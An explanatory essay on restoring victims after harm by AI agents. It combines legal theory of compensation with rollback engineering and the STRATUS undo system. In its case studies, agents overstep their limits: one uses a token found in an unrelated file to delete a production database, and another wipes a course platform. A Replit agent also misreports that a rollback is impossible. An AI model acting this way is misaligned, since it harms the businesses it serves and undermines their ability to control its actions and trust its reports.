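# Restoring the earlier state as a remedy for harm caused by AI systems

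## What it means to restore someone after a harm

When an AI system does damage, the first remedy offered is often to put things back as they were. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's files. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands itself. An engineer can copy the files back from a backup. Similarly, a platform can reopen an account that its moderation system closed by mistake, and an exchange can cancel a trade that a faulty program made at an absurd price. Engineers call this kind of repair, which returns a system to an earlier state, a rollback.

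Lawyers usually start from the principle that a remedy should put the victim where they would be if the wrong had not happened, known as *restitutio in integrum*. Returning the data, the account or the money may not be enough to meet this standard. For example, a company that recovers its files after two days has still gone two days without them, and someone may owe it something for that time.

### Where the victim would have been

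The best-known statement of the principle comes from *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company*, which the House of Lords decided on 13 February 1880. James Livingstone owned about an acre and a half of land near Airdrie in Scotland, with miners' cottages on it. A company that leased the coal under the surrounding land also dug out the coal under Livingstone's plot. Neither side knew that this coal was his. By the time the mistake was discovered, the company had disposed of the coal, and the digging had cracked the cottages.

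In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co*, nobody could put back the coal that had been taken, so the court had to settle on a sum of money. Lord Blackburn said that the sum should, "as nearly as possible", put the injured party in "the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. He added that a court would be harder on someone who did wrong knowingly.

Livingstone's plot was too small to mine by itself, so he would never have dug the coal and sold it at the market price. He would have let the company next door take it for a royalty, which his own witness put at £171 7s. 6d. The damage to the cottages came to another £200. A lower court judge had allowed him the market value of the coal less the cost of mining it, but the House of Lords upheld an award based on the royalty plus payment for the damage.

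American lawyers call the same target the rightful position. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* summarizes US law on civil wrongs, and its section on the general measure of damages is titled "Restoring the Rightful Position." The institute's members approved that section in 2022.

The rightful position is where the victim would be now if the wrong had not happened, but it is easy to confuse with the position the victim held just before the wrong. Encarnacion (2024), in *Making Whole, Making Better, and Accommodating Resilience*, notes that courts often confuse the two, and cites a US appeals court that described damages as returning a plaintiff to a "pre-injury position". The confusion makes little practical difference for Encarnacion's own subject, which is mostly damaged property, but it matters a great deal for a rollback. A rollback restores the latest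 state that somebody saved, while the rightful position keeps changing even as engineers carry out the rollback.

Sometimes a victim can't be returned to exactly their earlier position because the only replacement for sale is better than what they lost. In *Burr v. Clark*, a 1948 case that Encarnacion discusses, a technician came to fix an old boiler that had cost $50 and destroyed it. The owners couldn't find a used one, so they bought a new one and recovered the full $315.32. Many courts would have deducted something for the improvement. If a new boiler costs $1,000 and lasts 25 years, and the old one had five years left, the owner would get $200 under one common method. Encarnacion thinks such deductions are often unfair, because the victim never asked to buy a new boiler. The same dispute could arise when a company has to replace a wrecked server with a newer model.

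### How a rollback works

A database is an organised store of data, such as a shop's orders. Its owners can protect it with snapshots and a log. A snapshot is a complete copy of the data at one moment. Copying everything takes time and storage, so a small company may take only one snapshot a night. Between snapshots, the database software can keep a log, which lists every change in sequence, such as a new order at 10.14 and a corrected address at 10.15.

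To restore the database, an engineer goes through roughly these steps:

1. Load the most recent undamaged snapshot onto a working machine.
2. Replay the log from the moment of the snapshot, change by change.
3. Stop just before the harmful command. The log contains that command too, and a full replay would repeat the damage.
4. Check the result and reconnect the programs that depend on it.

If the whole log is intact, the restored database matches its state a moment before the loss. But often the log is damaged or missing. It may have been on the same disk as the data, or the command that deleted the database may have deleted the log too. The engineer then has only the snapshot, and everything people entered after it was taken is gone. The recovery gap is the data created between the last usable copy and the loss. The last usable copy may be older than the latest snapshot, since companies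 sometimes discover during an emergency that last night's snapshot is corrupt.

Recovery time runs from the loss until people can work again, including the time spent noticing the problem, finding the right copy and copying it back. Engineers set targets for both data loss and recovery time. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of data a company is prepared to lose, and the recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to be down. Meeting one target does not guarantee meeting the other. A company with a perfect log and one snapshot a month should lose almost nothing, but it may wait many hours while the software replays weeks of changes.

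A rollback also cannot undo external effects, which are results outside the system being rolled back. For example, restoring a database cannot take back an email that a customer has already read. The most anyone can do is take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund after a payment.

### The loss that remains

A subtraction gives the distance between what a rollback achieves and what the legal principle requires:

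Residual loss = rightful position now − position after restoration

Both positions are assessed at the same moment, just after the restoration, so the comparison includes the hours spent waiting for it. This follows the usual legal idea of loss. Steel, in *Damages Without Loss*, defines a loss as a comparison between the condition a person is actually in and the better condition they would have been in if the event had not occurred.

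For a system that goes down and comes back, residual loss has four parts:

- work lost in the recovery gap, including the labour of entering it again;
- loss during the outage, such as missed sales, which is a form of consequential loss (loss that follows from the first damage);
- effects on third parties, who may have no contract with whoever caused the damage;
- non-material harm, which has no market price, such as distress or a damaged reputation.

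In an invented example, an online shop sells lamps and makes £15 profit on each order. It takes a snapshot at midnight. At 3 p.m., an AI agent tidying up old records deletes the whole orders database, including the log. Engineers restore the midnight snapshot, and the shop is running again at 9 p.m.

The 15-hour recovery gap contains 180 orders. Staff rebuild 150 of them from payment records and emails, which takes 20 hours at £18 an hour. They cannot work out what the other 30 customers ordered, so the shop refunds them and loses the profit. During the six-hour outage the shop would normally have taken another 90 orders. Thirty of those customers come back the next day and 60 buy their lamps elsewhere. A self-employed courier makes a wasted trip at a cost of £45, and twelve customers who paid £5 each for next-day delivery get their parcels late.

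| Part of the residual loss | Calculation | Amount | Who bears it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work lost in the recovery gap | 20 hours × £18, plus 30 orders × £15 | £810 | The shop |
| Loss during the outage | 60 orders × £15 | £900 | The shop |
| Effects on third parties | £45, plus 12 × £5 | £105 | The courier and the customers |
| Non-material harm | No market price | Unpriced | The owner, staff and customers |

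The engineers have restored the database, but £1,815 is still missing, plus whatever the owner's evening was worth. At 9 p.m. the restored database holds none of that day's orders. It held 180 at 2:59 p.m., just before the deletion, and would have held 270 by 9 p.m. if nothing had been deleted. Even a perfect return to the moment before the deletion would leave the shop 90 orders short of its rightful position.

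Better engineering can prevent some of this harm. If the log had survived on another machine, almost all of the £810 would have been avoided, but not the £900. If the outage had lasted one hour instead of six, the shop would have lost about ten sales, or £150.

In England, uncertainty about the £900 need not defeat the claim, though the agent's maker might object that the figure is guesswork because it depends on orders that nobody placed. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026) describes a loss that was much harder to estimate. A girl who suffered a brain injury at birth in 2015, and will probably live to 29, sought compensation for earnings in the years she will not be alive. The judges held by four to one that she could claim it. Where someone has clearly suffered a substantial loss, a court must assess it as best it can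 on the evidence. Lady Rose dissented, on the ground that one can infer nothing from average earnings about what this particular child would have earned. A shop with years of sales figures has far better evidence of what it would have sold in the missing afternoon.

Courts also limit claims in other ways. Under the rule on avoidable consequences in ALI's restatement, a victim generally cannot recover for losses that reasonable effort would have prevented. If the lamp shop had ignored its payment records and refunded all 180 customers, it would have given up £2,700 in profit and would struggle to recover the extra £1,890. The courier's claim for £45 is even more doubtful, because English and American courts are reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses when they have no contract with the wrongdoer. *Restitutio in integrum* is the starting point, but some loss goes uncompensated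 even when the victim has a good claim. As *An Essay on Private Remedies* puts it, "not all the effects of a legal wrong are covered".

### Why a broken duty still demands something

Somebody had a duty not to delete the lamp shop's orders. They broke that duty, and nobody can go back and keep it. So where does the duty to make up the rest come from?

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *What is Tort Law For?*, answered with an example from Neil MacCormick. A parent promises to take the children to the beach today, but an emergency prevents it. Once the day has passed, it is too late to keep the promise. Yet the parent plainly ought to take them tomorrow, or on the next sunny day, or to the ice rink if the sun never comes out.

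Gardner's explanation depends on the difference between a duty and the reasons for it. A person either performs a duty or fails to, and the duty ends once the time for performing it has passed. The reasons for it can remain after that and can be partly satisfied. One reason for going to the beach was to spare the children disappointment, and the parent can still spare them some of it. Because these reasons remain but can no longer be fully satisfied, they support a new duty to do the next best thing. Gardner calls this the continuity thesis.

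Under the thesis, how much repair is enough after a rollback depends on why the duty existed. The shop needed its orders to sell and deliver lamps, so restoring the database serves those reasons in part, and rebuilding the 150 orders by hand serves them further. Any reasons still unserved continue to matter, though Gardner accepts that other considerations can outweigh them. His example is a bus passenger who has underpaid by a tiny sum, where paying later might cause more paperwork than the money is worth.

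Some theorists of private law reject this view and hold that a wrongdoer has no legal duty to pay damages until a court orders it. If they are right, the law lets a company restore the data and do nothing more before judgment. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) defends Gardner against his critics. The dispute matters more for when the company's duty begins than for how much it owes. On Gardner's account, the company should be looking for the next best thing on the evening of the deletion, whether or not anyone sues.

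### Replacing means and replacing ends

Gardner leaves open what may count as next best. The ice rink is a fair substitute for the beach if the point was a day out together, but a poor one if the children wanted to swim in the sea. In *Theories of compensation*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (1989) distinguishes between two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to pursue the same ends, such as an artificial limb for someone who has lost a leg or a sighted assistant for someone who has gone blind. Ends-displacing compensation gives them something else to enjoy in place of an end they have lost. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for the bereaved.

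According to Goodin, economists think this distinction matters little, because if a person is equally content with either package, the cheaper one will do. Goodin replies that people's preferences have more structure than that, and that means-replacing compensation is morally better. Chapman (1991), in *Compensatory Justice*, summarises Goodin's later reasoning that compensation protects the plans and projects people have built around what they expected to have. A cruise offered as compensation may be pleasant, but it does not help people carry out those plans.

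Restoring files from a backup is a good remedy because it lets the owner carry on with the same project. It is restoration in kind, the return or repair of the thing itself, which German law treats as the default remedy. *The Irreplaceability of Place* (Madock 2021) gives a computer as an example of something a person can lose without much regret, provided that somebody has backed up the work on it. A year's free subscription for a family whose photographs are gone for good is clearly ends-displacing compensation, which offers people something else of value instead of helping them pursue the same ends as before. For some losses, both kinds of remedy may fail. *The Irreplaceability of Place* argues this about island peoples who lose their homeland, and adds that ends-displacing compensation can sometimes worsen the harm.

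Someone can also owe something when residual loss is zero. Steel imagines a computer malfunction that posts naked pictures of someone in a coma. The person may never know, and may be no worse off by any before-and-after comparison, but an English court would probably award substantial damages. Steel argues that such awards do not compensate for loss, and justifies them partly by arguing that a wrongdoer must still serve the goal of the duty they broke, which is close to Gardner's view. In Chapman's summary, the philosopher Gerald Gaus goes further, holding that a wrong shows disrespect for a person and that repaying the harm cannot put this right. If Gaus is right, no sum of money can fully restore a person who has been wronged, and the subtraction above measures only the part of the damage that repayment can repair.

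### Restoring the victim and preventing a repeat

Repairing the harm to a victim and preventing a repeat are separate tasks, and courts have separate orders for them. ALI's restatement covers both injunctions against threatened or continuing wrongs and injunctions that reverse the effects of a completed wrong. In the lamp shop, restoring the snapshot leaves the agent with the same access it had at 3 p.m., so it could delete the orders again tomorrow. Taking away its ability to delete protects the shop from then on but does nothing for the 30 customers who never got their lamps.

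The two tasks affect each other through money. Gardner accepts that the prospect of paying damages deters wrongdoing, and he counts this as part of the point of making people pay. He denies that it can be the whole point, since a duty that existed only to deter would weaken as people stopped complying with it. The deterrent effect depends on how much of the loss the wrongdoer has to cover. If the agent's maker pays only for the engineers' evening of work, the shop, the courier and the customers bear the other £1,815, and the maker has less reason to fix the agent.

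## A coding agent deletes a company's database: PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car rental businesses use to handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and seemed to have deleted the recent backups too. PocketOS had its data back on Sunday, but the rental firms had already worked through Saturday without their bookings.

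The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud hosting company, hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway replied the following Tuesday with a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on what happened to the backups.

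### The deletion

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. According to Crane, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that a customer rents from Railway.

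To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent then sent a command, volumeDelete, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

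Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had not checked whether staging and the live service shared the volume. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far. The reply is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, although a wrong guess about staging would fit the events.

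Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that destroy live systems, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane argues that a model can disregard written rules, so the system that receives a dangerous command has to be able to refuse it. Railway already had a safeguard for people who deleted a volume through its website. It kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but deletions through the API had no such delay.

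Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions. When critics said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

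### Two recoveries

Crane alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

PocketOS restored its newest usable copy, which was three months old. The software ran again, but the data recorded since that copy was missing. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Customers who had signed up with PocketOS since January had no accounts.

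Crane spent that day helping the rental firms rebuild their bookings from card payment histories at Stripe, calendars linked to the software, and confirmation emails. PC Gamer reported that he was up for two days straight. A rollback usually cannot reverse effects outside the system, but here those effects helped, since the agent could not delete an email that was already in a customer's inbox. The outside records were still a poor substitute for the database. A payment record, for example, shows who paid and how much, but it may not show which car they booked.

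Because the restored database came from an old copy, it had no record of the newer PocketOS customers, whom Stripe was still billing. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to fix.

The second recovery came on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News) reported that Crane had announced Railway's recovery of the data, and that both he and Cooper said it took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch about the problem, not when the agent deleted the volume. PocketOS had been without its current data for about two days. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full", and Railway said it was restored in full.

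### Whether the backups survived

According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the command destroyed both. He quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". He argues that such copies are hardly backups, because anything that destroys the original also destroys them.

Abdelwahab writes that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. He says the agent's command set off a chain of further deletions, which made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen.

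The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they refer to different copies. The backups Crane could see may really have been deleted, in line with the documentation's warning, while offsite copies that he could not see survived. But Abdelwahab's wording is ambiguous. His phrase "look unavailable" suggests that the customer's own backups still existed, yet he also says that Railway has since delayed "the delete on the backups themselves", which suggests that the command had been deleting them. Railway has not said plainly which copy it used.

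The distinction made no difference to PocketOS on Saturday, because a backup that the owner cannot see or load does not help a clerk with a customer at the counter, even if an engineer elsewhere could restore it in half an hour.

### What the full recovery left undone

Sunday's recovery closed most of the three-month gap but did much less to reduce the other parts of the residual loss. Nobody has published a figure for any of those parts.

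| Part of the residual loss | After the first restore | After the full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost in the recovery gap | Three months of bookings and sign-ups | The labour of rebuilding bookings, much of it now redundant, and of merging the two sets of records |
| Loss during the outage | PocketOS's staff drop other work, and customers may leave | The time stays lost, and so does any customer who left |
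| Effects on third parties | Rental firms work by hand, people wait for cars, and Stripe bills customers who have no account | The Saturday stays lost, but staff can correct the bills |
| Non-material harm | Strain on Crane and the rental staff, and damage to their reputations | Some of the damage to reputations may fade |

The rental firms probably suffered most. They had not chosen the agent or created the token, and many had probably never heard of Railway. Some were small businesses whose regular customers would blame the person behind the counter for the delay.

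### Merging two versions of the same business

By Sunday PocketOS had two versions of its records. The recovered database contained everything up to Friday afternoon. The working database held the three-month-old copy plus whatever people had entered since the first restore. Switching to the recovered version would lose the weekend's changes, while adding one to the other would duplicate every booking that Crane and his customers had rebuilt by hand.

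Abdelwahab's post does not explain how PocketOS dealt with this. In an ordinary restore, according to Railway's documentation, the previous volume stays in the customer's project, disconnected from the running service. This lets an engineer compare two versions, but somebody still has to combine them. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Pause new entries and keep an untouched copy of both databases.
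2. Use the recovered database as the base, since it is more complete.
3. List every record that people added or changed in the working database after the first restore.
4. Set aside the rebuilt bookings whose originals are in the recovered database. A Stripe payment number is a good way to match them, because it is the same in both.
5. Copy the remaining weekend records across and give them new numbers.
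6. Send anything contradictory to a person.

The new numbers in step 5 prevent one customer's booking from overwriting another's. Suppose the old copy ended at booking 5,000 and the recovered database at booking 8,000. The first booking entered on Saturday would have become number 5,001, but the recovered database already has a booking 5,001, made by a different customer in January. Merging the records by number alone would replace one with the other. The Saturday booking has to become 8,001, and any invoice that refers to it has to change as well.

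Some contradictions between records have no technical solution. For example, a clerk might see an available car on Saturday and rent it to a walk-in customer for a week. On Sunday, the recovered database shows that someone else had reserved the same car for Tuesday. Both records are accurate, but there is only one car. Someone has to phone one of the customers and perhaps pay for a car from a competitor, which would be a compensating action.

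The billing mismatch should have become easier to fix after Sunday, because the recovered database included the missing accounts. But if staff had already cancelled a customer's subscription or opened a second account for them, they would have had to undo that too.

### Another customer who got a different answer

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted live data by mistake. Two volumes were in conflict and the database would not start, so the customer deleted one with the same volumeDelete command, but chose the wrong one. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, the customer asked whether Railway had any copy at all, "even a block-level snapshot".

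A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website. No one posted in the thread after that, and some weeks later an automated message marked it as solved.

This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement, two weeks later, that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any. If that was true on 13 April, a copy of this customer's data may well have existed. The employee may not have known about the disaster backups, or may not have had permission to use them to undo a customer's own mistake. The employee also mentioned a duplicate thread, where the customer may have got further help.

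The most visible difference between the two cases is publicity. Crane's post, in which he urged Railway's other customers to reconsider where they kept their data, had more than 6.8 million views within days. Cooper therefore had good commercial reasons to step in, apart from any personal ones. This doesn't prove that publicity got PocketOS its data back, but a customer with no audience could not have counted on the same help.

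PocketOS may not have been entitled to that help either. According to its documentation, Railway offers its databases without a service-level agreement, a contract promising a certain standard of service, unless the customer arranges one with the sales team. It advises customers to set up their own backups and to practise restoring them. Railway kept its disaster backups for failures of its own equipment, and PocketOS was lucky that they also covered data deleted by a customer's agent.

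### Copies the owners did not know they had

Something similar happened to Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free courses for data engineers. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent deleted the whole DataTalks.Club course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

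The cause was a mix-up over a file. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and lists what it manages in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began building duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to remove the duplicates and copied over the state file from his old computer. The agent then replaced the current file with the old one, which described the real platform, and used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it. The agent had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he had overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

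The automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. Around midnight Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Within the hour a support engineer found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. AWS took about 24 hours to restore it. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

Grigorev says AWS restored everything, but he does not say when the snapshot was taken. The last nightly backup in his records was from 2 a.m., about 21 hours before the deletion. If AWS used that one, any homework students handed in during the day would have been missing from the restored data. While he waited, he planned how to rescue the course then in progress. He writes that the loss would have been permanent for older courses without the restoration.

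In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He believed it at first and nearly missed the chance to recover the data, but he tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data himself.

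The agent's wrong answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. An owner who believes the data is gone may start again from nothing or overwrite the storage that still holds it. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. Anyone in this position should check with the company that stores the data before accepting an agent's account of what is left.

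William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also had a copy of his files elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* (November 2026), Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps deleted files for a limited time. Notes that one person writes at intervals are much easier to restore than a booking system. Nobody else had been adding to Baude's files while they were missing, so there was probably nothing to merge.

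### A television season whose backup failed

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition due to premiere on 22 November. No copy seemed to have survived. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relayed the claim that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server.

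The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4 investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. Unlike Aftonbladet's sources, TV4 spoke on the record, so the loss of the season should not count as an established case of harm by AI. TV4 might have its own reasons to prefer the explanation it gave, but no public evidence contradicts it.

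Whoever caused the deletion, it wiped out hundreds of days of work, according to an Aftonbladet estimate cited in Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026). The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. TV4's programme director said that having the raw material meant there was "no problem" apart from the lost time, but the time spent editing was most of what was lost. The editors also can't recreate every cut they made the first time, so viewers will see a somewhat different season.

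### Railway's 48-hour delay

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API to match its website. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, a volumeDelete command now starts a soft delete, which hides the volume but keeps the data for 48 hours, during which the owner can undo the deletion. Railway also delayed backup deletion.

A delayed delete would have spared PocketOS nearly all of its loss. Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so he could have undone it on Friday afternoon, before the rental counters opened the next morning. There would have been no three-month gap and hardly anything to merge. He also could have recovered the data himself, without asking Cooper for a favour.

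Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is true only of this command. Railway's 48-hour delay applies to deleting whole volumes, so it doesn't protect records that an agent erases after logging in to the database. The delay is also short for a small business. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the delay will have ended on Sunday afternoon.

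Beyond a delay, Crane had asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to a single purpose, backups stored away from the original data, and published recovery times. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers create tokens. Grigorev added his own safeguards without waiting for his provider. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and runs every destructive command himself. Each night an automatic process builds a working database from the latest backup and checks that it can read the data, so he should find out about a broken backup before he needs it.

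### Who paid

Crane had contacted a lawyer before he published his post. As of early December 2026, no lawsuit or payment was public, though a private settlement is possible. After the recovery, he and Cooper both talked about working together on better tools. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. As far as outsiders can tell, Railway recovered the data and improved its product, and everyone else bore their own losses. Grigorev blamed himself and paid the higher AWS bill.

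The companies' contracts make that outcome likely. Cursor's *Terms of Service* limit its liability, and the opening paragraphs warn users that this affects their rights. According to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025), Cursor added a passage in June 2025 on the weaknesses of AI suggestions, which makes users bear all the risks of using them. PocketOS might argue that a suggestion is something a person can reject, and that Crane had no chance to reject a command the agent ran by itself. Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, its contract for business customers, excludes all liability for features still in testing, but Crane's post doesn't indicate that he was using such a feature.

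Railway's terms cap the damages a customer can claim. Caps in software contracts often equal the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and the contracts often exclude lost profits as well. Under such a cap, a company that pays its host $200 a month can recover at most $2,400 for a mistake that costs it $20,000, even if the host admits fault. The other $17,600 is residual loss that the company agreed to bear when it signed up. The principle of *restitutio in integrum* would make the host pay the whole $20,000, but the cap applies unless a court refuses to enforce it.

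Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all activity under their account, which could include what an agent does. These terms matter more for someone like Grigorev, who used Anthropic's own coding tool, than for PocketOS, which used the model through Cursor and may have had no contract with Anthropic covering that use.

The rental firms had not signed any of these contracts, so the caps do not bind them. But without a contract they would struggle to recover purely financial losses from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. Their most promising claim is against PocketOS, which sold them the software. If its own terms did not limit such claims, PocketOS could owe its customers for all their losses that Saturday while recovering only a few months' fees from its suppliers.

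## Software that undoes an agent's actions: STRATUS and later systems

PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company intervened. Researchers are trying to make such recoveries routine with software that records an agent's actions and reverses them when something goes wrong. The basic techniques come from database research in the 1980s. They work well on data inside one system but much less well on actions the agent has taken outside it.

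### Compensating actions in reverse order

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If a bank transfer fails after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, the database cancels the withdrawal. To do this, the database may have to block other users from the affected records until the transaction ends. That hardly matters for a transfer that takes milliseconds, but a job that takes hours would keep anyone who needs those records waiting.

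Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Other people's transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend whatever the job has partly done. Programmers usually pair each step with its own compensating action and run these in reverse order. If the fourth step of a job fails, the sequence is:

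step 1 → step 2 → step 3 → step 4 fails → compensate 3 → compensate 2 → compensate 1

The order in which the software undoes actions matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a job creates a customer account and then makes a purchase under it, the software has to undo the purchase first, or the purchase will refer to an account that no longer exists.

The disadvantage of a saga is that each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can act on the results of a job that later fails. For example, a saga might reserve the last car at a rental counter and cancel the reservation an hour later. The cancellation returns the database to its earlier state, but the rental firm has still lost a sale if a customer asked for a car during that hour and went to a competitor.

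### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, dealt with a different problem. Someone who runs a server may make a mistake and not discover it for days. Restoring an old snapshot would remove the mistake, but it would also remove everything that users had done since. Brown and Patterson built a tool called Operator Undo and tried it on an email server. It works in three stages, which their Berkeley research project called the three Rs in a slide titled *Support Operator Trial and Error?*:

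1. Rewind: return the whole system to a state before the mistake.
2. Repair: fix the fault, by hand or automatically.
3. Redo: replay what users did after that point, this time on the repaired system.

Operator Undo continues past the harmful command instead of stopping just before it, as an ordinary restore does, so users keep the work they did after the mistake. The email version slowed the server only slightly and could store days or weeks of its log on a single disk.

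However, replaying old actions on a repaired system can produce different results. For example, a broken email filter might let through a fraudulent message, which a user reads and answers. During the replay, the repaired filter catches the message, and it vanishes from the user's mailbox. The user remembers reading it and may think the server is losing mail. Brown and Patterson's tool therefore tracks inconsistencies that people outside the system can see and compensates for them. For email, it explains to users why a message they have already seen has changed or disappeared. This clears up the confusion but can't take back what the user told the fraudster.

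Email suits this method unusually well. Users send and read mail through two standard protocols, so the software can log everything they do. An AI agent that can run any command, use a web browser and make payments isn't limited to a few protocols, so its actions are much harder to record and replay.

### How STRATUS works

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied the idea of undo to AI agents that repair cloud services. When an online service fails, engineers have to find the fault and fix it quickly, and a bad fix can make the failure worse. STRATUS is meant to do this work without a human. It divides the job between four agents:

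- a detection agent, which notices that something has failed;
- a diagnosis agent, which looks for the faulty part and the cause;
- a mitigation agent, which plans a fix and carries it out;
- an undo agent, which reverses a fix that made things worse.

The detection and diagnosis agents can only read information. The other two can change the system, but never at the same time.

The mitigation agent works in transactions of at most 20 commands. Before the first command, STRATUS records the state of the system. The agent then runs its commands in order, and STRATUS checks whether the failure is worse than it was at the start. If the system has not crashed and the failure is no worse, the transaction commits, meaning the changes stay. Otherwise the transaction aborts and the undo agent restores the recorded state.

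The comparison uses a severity measure:

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here, s is the state of the system, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken promises about the quality of service, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts. A total crash has infinite severity. If all three weights are 1, a system with nine alerts, four broken promises and two unhealthy machines has a severity of 15.

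In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30. Because it ends higher than it began, STRATUS aborts the transaction and severity returns to 15. In another example, the agent moves work off a machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9. This transaction commits because STRATUS compares only the starting and final severity. A stricter rule that stopped the agent at 18 would have prevented a good repair.

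From these rules, Chen and colleagues prove that severity after a finished transaction is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure, a property they call transactional no-regression. The proof considers each possible event. Reading information changes nothing, the rules prevent a commit from raising severity, and an abort brings back the earlier state. This last step assumes that the undo agent restores that state exactly.

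STRATUS tries to make this assumption true in two ways. First, it allows only actions that have a matching undo operation. It blocks some destructive commands and replaces others with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Railway's delayed deletion follows the same principle.

The second is a stack, a list from which the newest entry is removed first. Each time the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds an entry with the action and the earlier state of what it changed. To undo a transaction, the undo agent removes entries from the top one by one and restores each earlier state. If the mitigation agent has changed the same service twice, the stack holds the service's original state and, above that, its state after the first change. Restoring them from the top down returns the service to its original state, while the opposite order would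 leave it as it was after the first change.

Undoing changes is easier because STRATUS works on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running online services. Engineers describe the state they want and Kubernetes works to reach it, so undoing a change often just means resubmitting the earlier description. Chen and colleagues admit that their undo agent is "arguably not intelligent", since it goes through the stack mechanically. That is probably an advantage, because a language model improvising an undo could make a new mistake.

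### What the severity measure leaves out

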